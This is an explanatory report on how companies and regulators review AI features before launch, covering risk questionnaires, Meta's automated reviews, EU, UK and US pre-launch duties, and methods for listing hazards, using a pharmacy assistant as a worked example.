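| Change of default | Does it alter anyone's privacy settings? | Will anything switch on or become public without the user choosing it? |

A failure is more serious when a feature involves minors, health questions or pictures of real people. When an agent acts without confirmation, the user loses a chance to notice a mistake. New data, a new audience or a new default can make an earlier review obsolete.

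Suppose the team behind a photo app wants to add a button that restyles pictures. With the weak wording, the team could honestly answer no to all seven questions, because the app is for everyone, the button edits pictures rather than creating them, and the photos are already on the phone. The form would then rate the change as low risk. After the launch, a 14-year-old uploads a photo of a classmate and asks for fewer clothes. The weak wording missed this risk because it asked about the team's intentions rather than what the button allowed people to do. With the better wording, the team would have had to answer yes at least twice.

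A question such as "Is this feature high-risk?" is worse than any of the weak ones above, because it lets the person with the most reason to say no make the whole decision. An answer of "I don't know" should count as a yes. Companies also need to watch for features that launch in stages. If a chatbot starts storing personal details in March, uses them in its replies in May and does both by default in June, each step may look minor compared with the previous one. The form should require a comparison with the version that reviewers last studied, which may be several releases old.

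A company can easily test a questionnaire before relying on it by filling it in for features that are known to have caused harm, using only what each team knew before launch. If the option that put private ChatGPT conversations into search results comes out as low risk, the questions need rewriting.

### Who does the reviewing

The people who build a feature know which data it reads and which shortcuts they took, and they can often fix a flaw on the day they find it. But they also want to launch. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, says that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is not what the company mainly judges them on. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. In Krieger's experience, some self-assessments had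 "become box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Builders are also badly placed to notice a control that strangers would misread.

A central team has less reason to care about any one launch date, and it sees the same mistake turn up in different products. But it knows each product less well, depends on what the builders tell it, and can cause resentment by delaying launches. It also answers to the same executives as the product teams. Microsoft splits the work: product teams carry out a baseline assessment, and central teams evaluate the products with the highest stakes. The company's AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. Microsoft does nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year, so most features never get this kind of attention. It also has "champions" inside its product groups who help colleagues apply its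 rules and give the central team contacts who know the product well.

Outside experts can supply knowledge that the company lacks. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, assessed Copilot Health before its release. Microsoft also worked with ten firms specialising in general AI risk and red-teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. But outsiders are expensive, and they see only what the company shows them. They often arrive when the design is already fixed, and if the company pays them, it can decline to hire them again.

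The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that a risk assessment needs expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use the product and whom it will affect. This is a good reason to mix the three kinds of reviewer. The builders can explain how the restyling button works, a central reviewer may remember an earlier scandal with a similar tool, and a teacher could describe what pupils would do with the button in the first week.

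Reviewers' independence depends more on their power than on their place in the organisation. One sign of that power is that they sometimes reject a feature. In 2023, Microsoft said that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Its totals for Sensitive Uses count submissions, but the number of launches that reviewers changed or blocked would be more informative, because a company could process thousands of submissions without stopping one. Reviewers also need some say over which features they see. Otherwise, even reviewers willing to block a launch will examine only what the product team chooses to send them.

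### How Meta automated its reviews

This last problem is central to a dispute about Meta. For years, people there reviewed new features by default, checking whether a change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread false or toxic content. An update could not go out to billions of users until they had approved it. A 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the privacy reviews compulsory.

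In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. According to internal documents they obtained, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which identifies the risk areas and sets requirements. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks or where the team wants more advice, but the product team decides which ones. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with the company's headquarters in Ireland.

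Current and former employees objected. One former executive expected more launches with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition", and therefore more harm. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible", because reviewers provided a human view of how things can go wrong. Krieger accepted that automation could streamline Meta's reviews but warned that too much of it would lower their quality. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more favourable. She thought automation could reduce duplicated work and was necessary for both speed and quality, as long as people checked it.

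Another former employee called faster reviews almost "self-defeating", because outsiders who examined Meta's new products regularly found problems that the company should have taken more seriously. But people did nearly all the reviewing when those products were released, so the complaint also counts against human review.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. It also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. The spending shows effort but is weak evidence that the new process works.

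In an interview for *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but he described the automation as a way to apply rules that people had written in advance, such as rules for deleting data. Anything that the automated review flagged, or that the rules did not cover, would go to a person. The process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, and he expected it to extend later to accessibility and copyright.

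Sherman's example is a good one. If a rule requires the company to delete a certain kind of data after 90 days, software will apply it every time, while a tired reviewer might forget, and little judgement is lost. But software can apply every rule perfectly to a wrong description of a feature. Someone also has to recognise that a case is novel before a person can review it, and under the plan that was often the product team. People could therefore decide every case identified as difficult while other difficult cases got through because nobody identified them, a problem Meta's reply did not address.

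In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), drawing on the *New York Times*, reported that AI would now review low-risk updates and people would audit them later. It said people would still review anything high-risk or novel. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Executives had reportedly grown frustrated that the risk team was slowing products down.

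Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* offers a more sympathetic interpretation. Meta had hired, fired and bought companies quickly in the early 2020s, so its earlier processes may well have been untidy, and a tidier process may need fewer people. This is plausible, but the critics' fear could still be justified, because a more consistent process can keep missing the same kind of problem.

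In March 2026, Protti publicly described a larger role for AI in the programme than Sherman had. AI fills in documents, finds the relevant legal requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing. It usually does the first pass, and experts then check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and consequential cases. Meta's goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Looking for problems in a proposal requires some judgement about what counts as a problem, which goes beyond applying a deletion rule.

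The new design answers part of the earlier criticism. If software reads the proposal and the code, triage no longer depends entirely on how the product team fills in a form. The software might detect that the restyling button accepts any photograph, even though the team answered no to every question. It is less clear whether it would also identify the risk to the classmate. An expert who receives a completed form may also think less critically than one who starts with a blank form.

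### Whether software misses more than people do

The dispute is about what share of risky launches each method lets through, which could be measured. Meta could take a random sample of proposed launches and give each one both to the software and to a human reviewer who cannot see the software's result. A panel with far more time would then study the same launches and count the risky ones that each method missed. The test needs human reviewers because nobody outside Meta knows how often they missed things when they reviewed everything, and without that number, the claim that reviews are worse than before can't be checked.

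Auditing the automated decisions takes less work, but a small audit can leave many mistakes undetected. Suppose software clears 90% of 20,000 launches a year, or 18,000, and auditors check 300 of those at random and find no mistakes. With 95% confidence, the true rate of misses is below about 3 divided by 300, or 1%, so as many as about 180 launches could still have a problem that nobody has noticed. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the auditors would have to check 3,000 launches and again find no mistakes. An audit done after launch also cannot protect the first people to use the feature.

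Comparing incident counts for launches that software cleared and launches that people reviewed would make the software look better than it is, because it gets the easy cases. Meta could avoid this bias by assigning borderline cases at random to software or human review. It could also add disguised versions of past harmful launches to the queue and check which ones the software sends to a person.

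Neither Meta nor its critics appear to have published anything of this kind. Protti writes that AI helps teams deal with concerns "faster and more accurately", but gives no miss rate, audit results or comparison with the years of human review. The former employees offer experience and a convincing account of incentives, but no count of harmful launches. Their case is strongest against letting product teams decide when to call in a person, and much weaker as evidence that software judges a given proposal worse than a busy reviewer would.

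Meta has published results on its engineering blog for a different automated tool, which scores code changes by risk. The company reported that engineers used the tool to release more than 10,000 changes "with minimal production impact" during one sensitive period in 2024, when it would previously have frozen such work. But the risk there is technical failure, which Meta's own monitoring can record, unlike most harm to bystanders.

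Meta's own assurances about privacy are also less credible than they were. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its data privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The ruling does not show that the review software works badly, but it is a reason to want independent evidence. Meta's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019 requires independent privacy audits every other year until 2039, and an auditor could use them to test the automated decisions. Oversight of the settlement is now in dispute. In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that the court, rather than the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over it, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

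## What the law requires before a feature is launched

Meta must review new products for privacy because it accepted orders from the FTC. Most companies are under no such order, so general law determines whether they must assess a feature before launch. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union (EU), the UK or the US requires a company to review every risk of every AI feature. Each law covers a particular kind of company, data or harm, so several laws may apply to a single launch, or none.

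| Law | Who must comply | What must exist before launch | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A risk assessment, if the new function is likely to have a critical impact | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU and UK data protection law | Any organisation that decides how and why to use personal data | An impact assessment, if the use is likely to be high-risk | €10 million or 2% of turnover (EU); £8.7 million or 2% (UK) |
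| UK Online Safety Act | Search services and services where users share content, of any size | A new risk assessment, if the change is significant | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| EU AI Act, ban on nudification | Suppliers of AI systems in the EU | Safeguards that reliably prevent such pictures | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly makers of AI for uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices | Risk management, testing and technical documents, from December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
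| California companion chatbot law | Operators of companion chatbots | A published protocol on suicide and self-harm | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation, if an injured user sues |

Where the table gives two figures for a fine, the higher one is the limit for a large company.

### Very large platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large. The latest designations, in August 2026, brought the number of companies to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

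Article 34 of the DSA requires these companies to assess four groups of risk: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to elections and public security; and harm to health, minors and people's well-being. A company must assess them once a year, and again before it deploys any function "likely to have a critical impact" on them. It must then reduce the risks it found, send the Commission a report and keep the supporting documents for three years. An outside auditor checks its compliance every year. The company has up to three months after the audit to publish its report.

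The DSA does not define a critical impact, so the company is the first to judge whether a feature would have one. Reviewers can sensibly ask whether the feature would make any conclusion in the last annual report untrue. If a social network had reported a low risk of fake nude pictures, a new button that edits any user's photo would clearly count as having a critical impact.

### The TikTok Lite case

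The first test of this duty concerned a rewards scheme rather than an AI feature. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for tasks such as watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, according to EUbusiness' *Tiktok accedes to EU demand to withdraw Lite Rewards*. The Commission feared the scheme was addictive, particularly for children. Shortly after the launch, the Commission demanded the risk assessment, according to Reuters' *TikTok withdraws 'Lite' rewards from EU to comply with tech rules* (2024), and TikTok missed the deadline.

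On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later, according to Decision Marketing's *TikTok waves white flag over ‘addictive’ Lite Rewards*. In August TikTok promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. These promises are legally binding, and breaking them could lead to a fine (European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*). The case took 105 days and was the first the Commission closed under the DSA, according to Tech Monitor.

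The Commission could move this fast because it asked for a document that should already have existed and did not need to prove that anyone had become addicted. But the scheme was running in two countries by then, so the duty had not prevented the launch. Because TikTok gave in, the Commission never had to rule on what makes an impact critical. TikTok lost a new promotion in one region, which is much easier to give up than a feature that a whole product depends on.

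### What changes for ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From then on, OpenAI will also have to consider whether each new function needs its own risk assessment before launching it in the EU.

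The legal basis for ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is its web search, which 159.1 million people in the EU use. Most people also use ChatGPT for conversations that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation does not appear to separate search from chat, and that the Commission has yet to settle how far the duties extend to the chat function. A narrow reading has precedent, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging service. But Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as one.

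The answer could determine whether OpenAI has to assess features like its safety summaries, which are notes that ChatGPT can consult about a user's earlier signs of crisis. On the broad reading, OpenAI would have to assess whether such a feature could critically affect users' mental well-being before releasing it. On the narrow reading, it might have to do so only if the feature changed how ChatGPT searches. The broad reading fits the product better, because a single conversation can move in and out of web search without the user noticing.

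The designation will also let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. OpenAI must also include its advertising system in its risk assessment. Weeks before the designation, it announced that it would bring advertisements in ChatGPT to countries across Europe.

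### Personal data and Snapchat's My AI

Data protection law also applies to much smaller companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The DPIA must describe what the organisation will do with the data and why, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts.

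The best-known dispute over an AI feature's DPIA concerned My AI, a Snapchat chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Snap released it to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to all users in April. Snap had assessed the risks before launch, but in October the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found the assessment inadequate, particularly on the risks to children aged 13 to 17. The ICO warned that it could order Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until Snap had done a proper assessment.

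Snap then produced a more thorough assessment and showed that it had put suitable protections in place. The ICO closed the inquiry in May 2024 without a fine. Stephen Almond, one of its executive directors, said the case should be "a warning shot for industry".

The case was a rather mild warning, since teenagers had been using the chatbot for more than five months by the time of the provisional finding, and it stayed available throughout. The case is more useful for showing that having a DPIA on file is not enough. The regulator will read it closely enough to notice if a risk to a particular age group is missing.

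A DPIA is also limited in scope because it starts from the handling of personal data. It is well suited to catching a chatbot that keeps a teenager's confessions and uses them to choose advertisements, but poorly suited to catching a wrong answer about which mushrooms are safe to eat, which would be just as dangerous if the company stored nothing.

### Significant changes under the UK Online Safety Act

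The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search services and to services that let users share content with one another. Each must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use it, the risk of content that is harmful to them. The first illegal content assessments were due in March 2025, and the first children's assessments in July 2025. Before making "any significant change" to its design or operation, a service must also assess the effects of that change and keep a written record.

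Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says in its guidance that a change is more likely to be significant if it affects a large share of users or a vulnerable group such as children, or if it alters the risk factors in the previous assessment. This test is easier to apply than the DSA's "critical impact" test, and its threshold is lower. A forum with 50,000 members that adds an image generator may well need a new assessment under the Act, but the DSA's duty would not apply to it.

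The Act's weakness is its definition of a service. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography could fall outside the definition, even though a conversation with it can be as dangerous as content on a social network. In February 2026, the government announced plans to apply the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

### The AI Act and the ban on nudification

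The EU's AI Act is the law most obviously aimed at AI products, but its main requirements for review before release do not apply yet. Once they do, makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will have to identify foreseeable risks, test the system before release and write technical documentation that an authority can check. In July 2026 the EU postponed the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

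The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first relevant standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A system already on the market when the rules start does not have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company with a questionable hiring tool therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027, and the postponement gives it more time to do so.

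Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, it has banned certain manipulative and exploitative uses of AI. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit pictures, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

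The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), prohibits the release of such a system if its intended purpose is to make this material. It also prohibits release if the system's design makes this material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the supplier lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards might include filters on requests and pictures, training the model to refuse, and ways to detect and report abuse. The supplier must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. A person or organisation using the system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

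The makers of the photo app with a button that restyles any picture do not intend it for undressing people, so a ban that covered only intended purposes would not have applied to them. Under the actual ban, they have to consider what users will foreseeably type, whether the model will repeatedly produce what users ask for, and whether the filter stops it. The law doesn't require a separate assessment document, but it calls for safeguards that "demonstrably prevent" the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and a company that ran no tests would have little evidence that its safeguards do either. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) describes the safeguards as a condition for entering the EU market.

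Testing whether a feature can generate child sexual abuse material raises a separate legal problem, because a successful test produces the material. The amending law allows red-teaming to check compliance, but only where national law provides a defence. Before the first test, reviewers need legal advice on whether such a defence covers them.

It is too early to judge the ban's effect. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU when the ban came into force, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Those sites' operators want the outcome the law prohibits, so no review before launch would have stopped them. The ban is more likely to influence companies with ordinary image tools, because they have business in Europe to lose.

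### The United States

No general US federal law requires a company to assess an AI feature before launch. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has used this power to punish companies for not testing. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to look for shoplifters without first testing its accuracy. Staff had followed or accused customers whom the system wrongly matched. The resulting order bans Rite Aid from using the technology for security for five years and requires a written assessment before it deploys any similar system afterwards.

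An order of this kind binds only the company that accepted it. Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC likewise requires a privacy review of every new or modified product before release, with a written record of the decisions. The requirement covers only privacy, but for Meta it applies more broadly than anything in the DSA because it does not depend on whether the impact is critical.

The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies with companion-style chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and xAI, to explain, among other things, how they test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. The order did not require them to run tests, but a company that had run none would have to admit this to an agency that can sue it. That gives product teams a practical reason to keep records of their testing.

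States have gone further with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. Under California's law, which took effect in January 2026, an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. It must publish the details on its website and, if it knows that a user is a minor, suggest a break at least every three hours.

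Neither law requires the operator to show before launch that its protocol works. A company could publish a good protocol for a chatbot that stops following it in long conversations. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to requiring a review. It offers suppliers a legal defence if they have a written policy that includes testing the chatbot before release to check that it poses no greater risk than a session with a licensed therapist.

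California's privacy regulations, also in force since January 2026, require a risk assessment similar to the European DPIA. A business must complete it before starting certain uses of personal data, such as letting software make significant decisions about people.

### Who decides what to assess

Most of these laws let the company first decide whether an impact is critical, a change significant or a use of data high-risk, and the company then writes the assessment itself. For example, X, the social network that includes the chatbot Grok, has published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and none of them assessed Grok, according to the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

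The reports were also weak on subjects they did cover. They treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access to the platform, and gave little attention to children who appear in pictures but have no account. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. That report showed little sign that anyone had investigated what a new image tool might do.

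Regulators say they can challenge a company's choice of what to assess. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok, partly to determine whether X assessed the relevant functions and submitted a report before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Leaving a feature out of the annual report therefore does not exempt it from the law. Vergnolle reaches the same conclusion by examining how the companies and the software are connected, and argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The ICO took a similar approach to the content of Snap's assessment.

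This is a good answer on the law, but it does little to protect the first people to use a feature. Regulators, auditors and researchers usually see an assessment after launch, if they see one at all. The TikTok case ended within four months, while the investigation into X was still open after ten. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new bans when it has not vigorously enforced its existing rules. She is right that the DSA already required X to look for risks, but the ban on nudification has the advantage of applying to suppliers of every size and not depending on what a company chose to report.

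Regulators could check these choices more easily if companies had to write down why they decided not to assess a launch. The AI Act will require something like this from December 2027. If a company believes its system is exempt from the high-risk rules even though the system belongs to a listed category, such as hiring, the company will have to document its reasons before release, and national authorities will be able to ask for them. The DSA has no explicit equivalent, so a platform may have no record of who decided that a new chatbot feature would not have a critical impact, or why.

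## Listing what could go wrong and estimating how often

Reviewers begin an assessment by working out what could go wrong, whether or not the law requires one. In an invented example, a pharmacy chain wants its app to include an assistant that answers questions about medicine doses, and expects 200,000 questions a day. The reviewers describe the feature before listing any hazards.

| | The pharmacy assistant |
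|---|---|
| Users | Patients, parents of sick children, people caring for an elderly relative |
| Bystanders | The child or relative who takes the medicine, and the pharmacists who deal with any mistakes |
| Data | Medicine leaflets and the customer's prescriptions from this chain, but nothing bought elsewhere or given in hospital |
| Actions | Answers questions, sets dose reminders, requests repeat prescriptions |
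| Defaults | On for every adult customer, with access to their prescriptions; reminders repeat until the customer stops them |
| Worst plausible use | At two in the morning, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish baby, and no pharmacist is available |

A reviewer can identify a hazard from even this short description. The assistant has information about a customer's blood thinner but not about ibuprofen they bought at a supermarket, and taking the two together can cause dangerous bleeding.

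### Three ways to find hazards

Reviewers can follow a single use from start to finish and ask what could go wrong at each step. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for investigating failures of clinical AI, separates the patient's situation, the input, the output, the user's interpretation, the action that follows and its consequence. These steps are just as useful before launch. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol syrup to give a two-year-old. A grandparent may already have given the child a dose. The app holds the parent's prescriptions but not the child's weight. The assistant may give a dose in millilitres that is right for one strength of syrup but far too much of a stronger one. The parent may measure it with the wrong spoon, then set a reminder that repeats every four hours with no end date. Too much paracetamol can damage the liver, and clear signs may take a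 day or more to appear, so the parent may not notice the harm.

A walk-through stays close to the design, so it can miss uses that the designers never considered. To find those, reviewers can imagine that the company has withdrawn the assistant six months after launch, and each can write down why before hearing anyone else's explanation. One might write that care homes began using it for their medicine rounds, with a single account for forty residents. Another might write that a teenager asked how many tablets would be fatal and got an answer about maximum doses. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment with 45 people in which reading imagined accounts of failure widened the range of harms that people named. But most participants had a technical background, and the researchers measured only how varied the harms were, not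 how likely or serious.

Reviewers can also search public collections of past failures, such as the AI Incident Database, and researchers have built tools to find the relevant reports. Farsight searches for reports whose text resembles the instructions a developer is writing for a model. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that ranks incidents by how closely their technology, operation and users match those of the planned product. For the pharmacy assistant, reviewers should also look at mistakes made by human pharmacists, because customers will ask the assistant the same questions.

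Reports of past problems overrepresent the kinds of people who write them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collected complaints about AI from Reddit and warns that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A pharmacy that relied on such a source would learn little about older customers, who take the most medicines.

### What the lists leave out

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) is the most relevant study of these methods. It took place in a London service where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a blood thinner that needs regular checks. The researchers ran two workshops on the same day, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups worked from the same diagram of the service. One group spent two hours asking "what if" questions about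 each step and listed 61 risks. The other listed 72 in six hours using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a more formal method in which a team lists how each step could fail and scores each failure.

Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks, including recording the wrong dose, and none of them had a full match on the other group's list.

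The overlap between the two lists gives a rough idea of how many risks both groups missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The smaller the marked share, the larger the estimated population. The lists had 61 and 72 risks, with about 23 in common if partial matches count as half, so the estimated total is 61 × 72 ÷ 23, or about 190. The two groups together had found about 110 of them. This assumes that the groups worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. Some risks are hard for anyone to notice, so the real total may be higher.

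Both groups largely missed problems in communication between the clinic and other health services, such as family doctors. Earlier investigations had strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose there, but the diagram covered only the clinic. The FMEA group also raised patients' understanding as a general subject, then set it aside because it did not fit the steps. A diagram of the pharmacy assistant could easily have the same fault if it ended when the answer appeared on the screen.

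Hospital studies have compared such lists with incidents that staff reported. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) found that two teams analysing the use of two antibiotics had missed the type of failure behind 9 of 22 reported incidents. In 7 of those 9, patients never received a dose. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found that a similar analysis of lung radiotherapy had missed 13 of 38 incidents. The samples are small and staff do not report every incident, but the results suggest that a careful team can miss a third or more of the problems that later occur. The pharmacy's reviewers might likewise concentrate on wrong answers and overlook reminders that never arrive.

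Khlaaf has a more basic objection to using FMEA for AI. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts break at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, so she recommends methods that examine the whole system. In one such method, systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts look for hazards in how people and components control one another. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two Google engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for the effort, although Google made this judgement about its own work and in hindsight.

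None of these studies tested a consumer chatbot, but their results support using at least two methods with different people and comparing the lists before treating them as complete.

### Help from language models

A language model can produce a long list of hazards in seconds, but studies suggest that models are better at listing hazards than at judging them. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked product safety experts to rate lists that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in 2023 for products such as hammers and window blinds. About 79% of the ratings for completeness were good or better, but about 70% of the ratings for its likelihood estimates were poor or fair. The lists also had serious omissions, and one expert noticed that the list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel. Other models listed different hazards, so asking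 several may help.

More recent models have a similar weakness. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses that car engineers had already done. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for describing how the hazard would arise in the particular situation, or above 0.261 for assigning the official risk class. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of hazards they wrongly put in the class with no special safety requirements from 14.9% to 41.0%. All the cases involved the same kind of malfunction, and stronger models have appeared since, so the exact figures may not apply to other work.

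A model may also list hazards that do not apply. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-120B a set of 120 statements that a certain risk did not apply to a certain product. All were supposed to be true, but the model disagreed with 55. Their own tool, which looks for published evidence first, disagreed with only 11. But when similarly worded statements were about real incidents, the tool missed 23 of 200 risks, while the model alone missed none. For example, the property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions, but the tool dismissed this risk because it found papers describing accurate ones. *LITMUS* also notes that a risk with no published record may be the most important one to raise.

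It also matters whether reviewers list hazards themselves before reading a model's list. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that people who read the model's list first tend to spend their time checking it and start to doubt hazards it left out. He estimates, but did not measure, that checking takes 60% to 70% of their effort. The concern is still reasonable. He cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Participants in *Privy* (2025) assessed privacy risks better with a language model's help, but worried about relying on it too much.

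As a simple precaution, the pharmacy's reviewers can finish their own list before asking a model what is missing. They should also be cautious about very positive evaluations of such tools. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for the studies, and that a busy product team may put in less effort than those volunteers.

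### Screening an idea before anyone builds it

Some hazards are a reason to reconsider the whole idea. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, CHI 2025) compares the minimum performance a task needs to be useful and avoid harm with the performance an AI system can realistically achieve. Moderate accuracy is enough for a voicemail transcript, because the recipient can guess the missing words, but a court transcript has to be nearly perfect. If a task needs more than the system can deliver, the idea is unworkable, and a team can find this out before writing any code.

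The researchers reviewed 774 cases, of which 261 involved harm, and turned the recurring causes into seven grids. Three grids address the main questions of whether the system will perform well enough, whether it will perform worse for some groups of people, and how serious its errors will be. The other four help a team answer those questions by covering the quality of the data, important facts the data leaves out, how many errors users expect and will tolerate, and how easily someone can notice and correct an error.

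The study compares two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that use public records to predict which children may end up in foster care. The first helps staff decide whether to investigate a report of mistreatment, so a false alarm can contribute to separating a family, and a missed case can leave a child in danger. The task needs excellent performance, but the records are patchy and reflect past bias. The second system, Hello Baby, picks out families with newborns and offers them support, which they can decline. A family picked by mistake gets an unnecessary offer. Similar data and predictions are good enough for the second task but not for the first.

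The pharmacy can apply the same test to its assistant. If the assistant gives a precise dose, it has to be right almost every time, because most customers could not recognise a wrong one. But it often won't have the customer's weight, kidney function or list of other medicines. The pharmacy could instead build an assistant that finds the relevant passage in the official leaflet, shows it word for word under the name and strength of the medicine, and passes questions about children to a pharmacist. Moderate performance could be enough for this version, because a customer has a fair chance of noticing the wrong leaflet.

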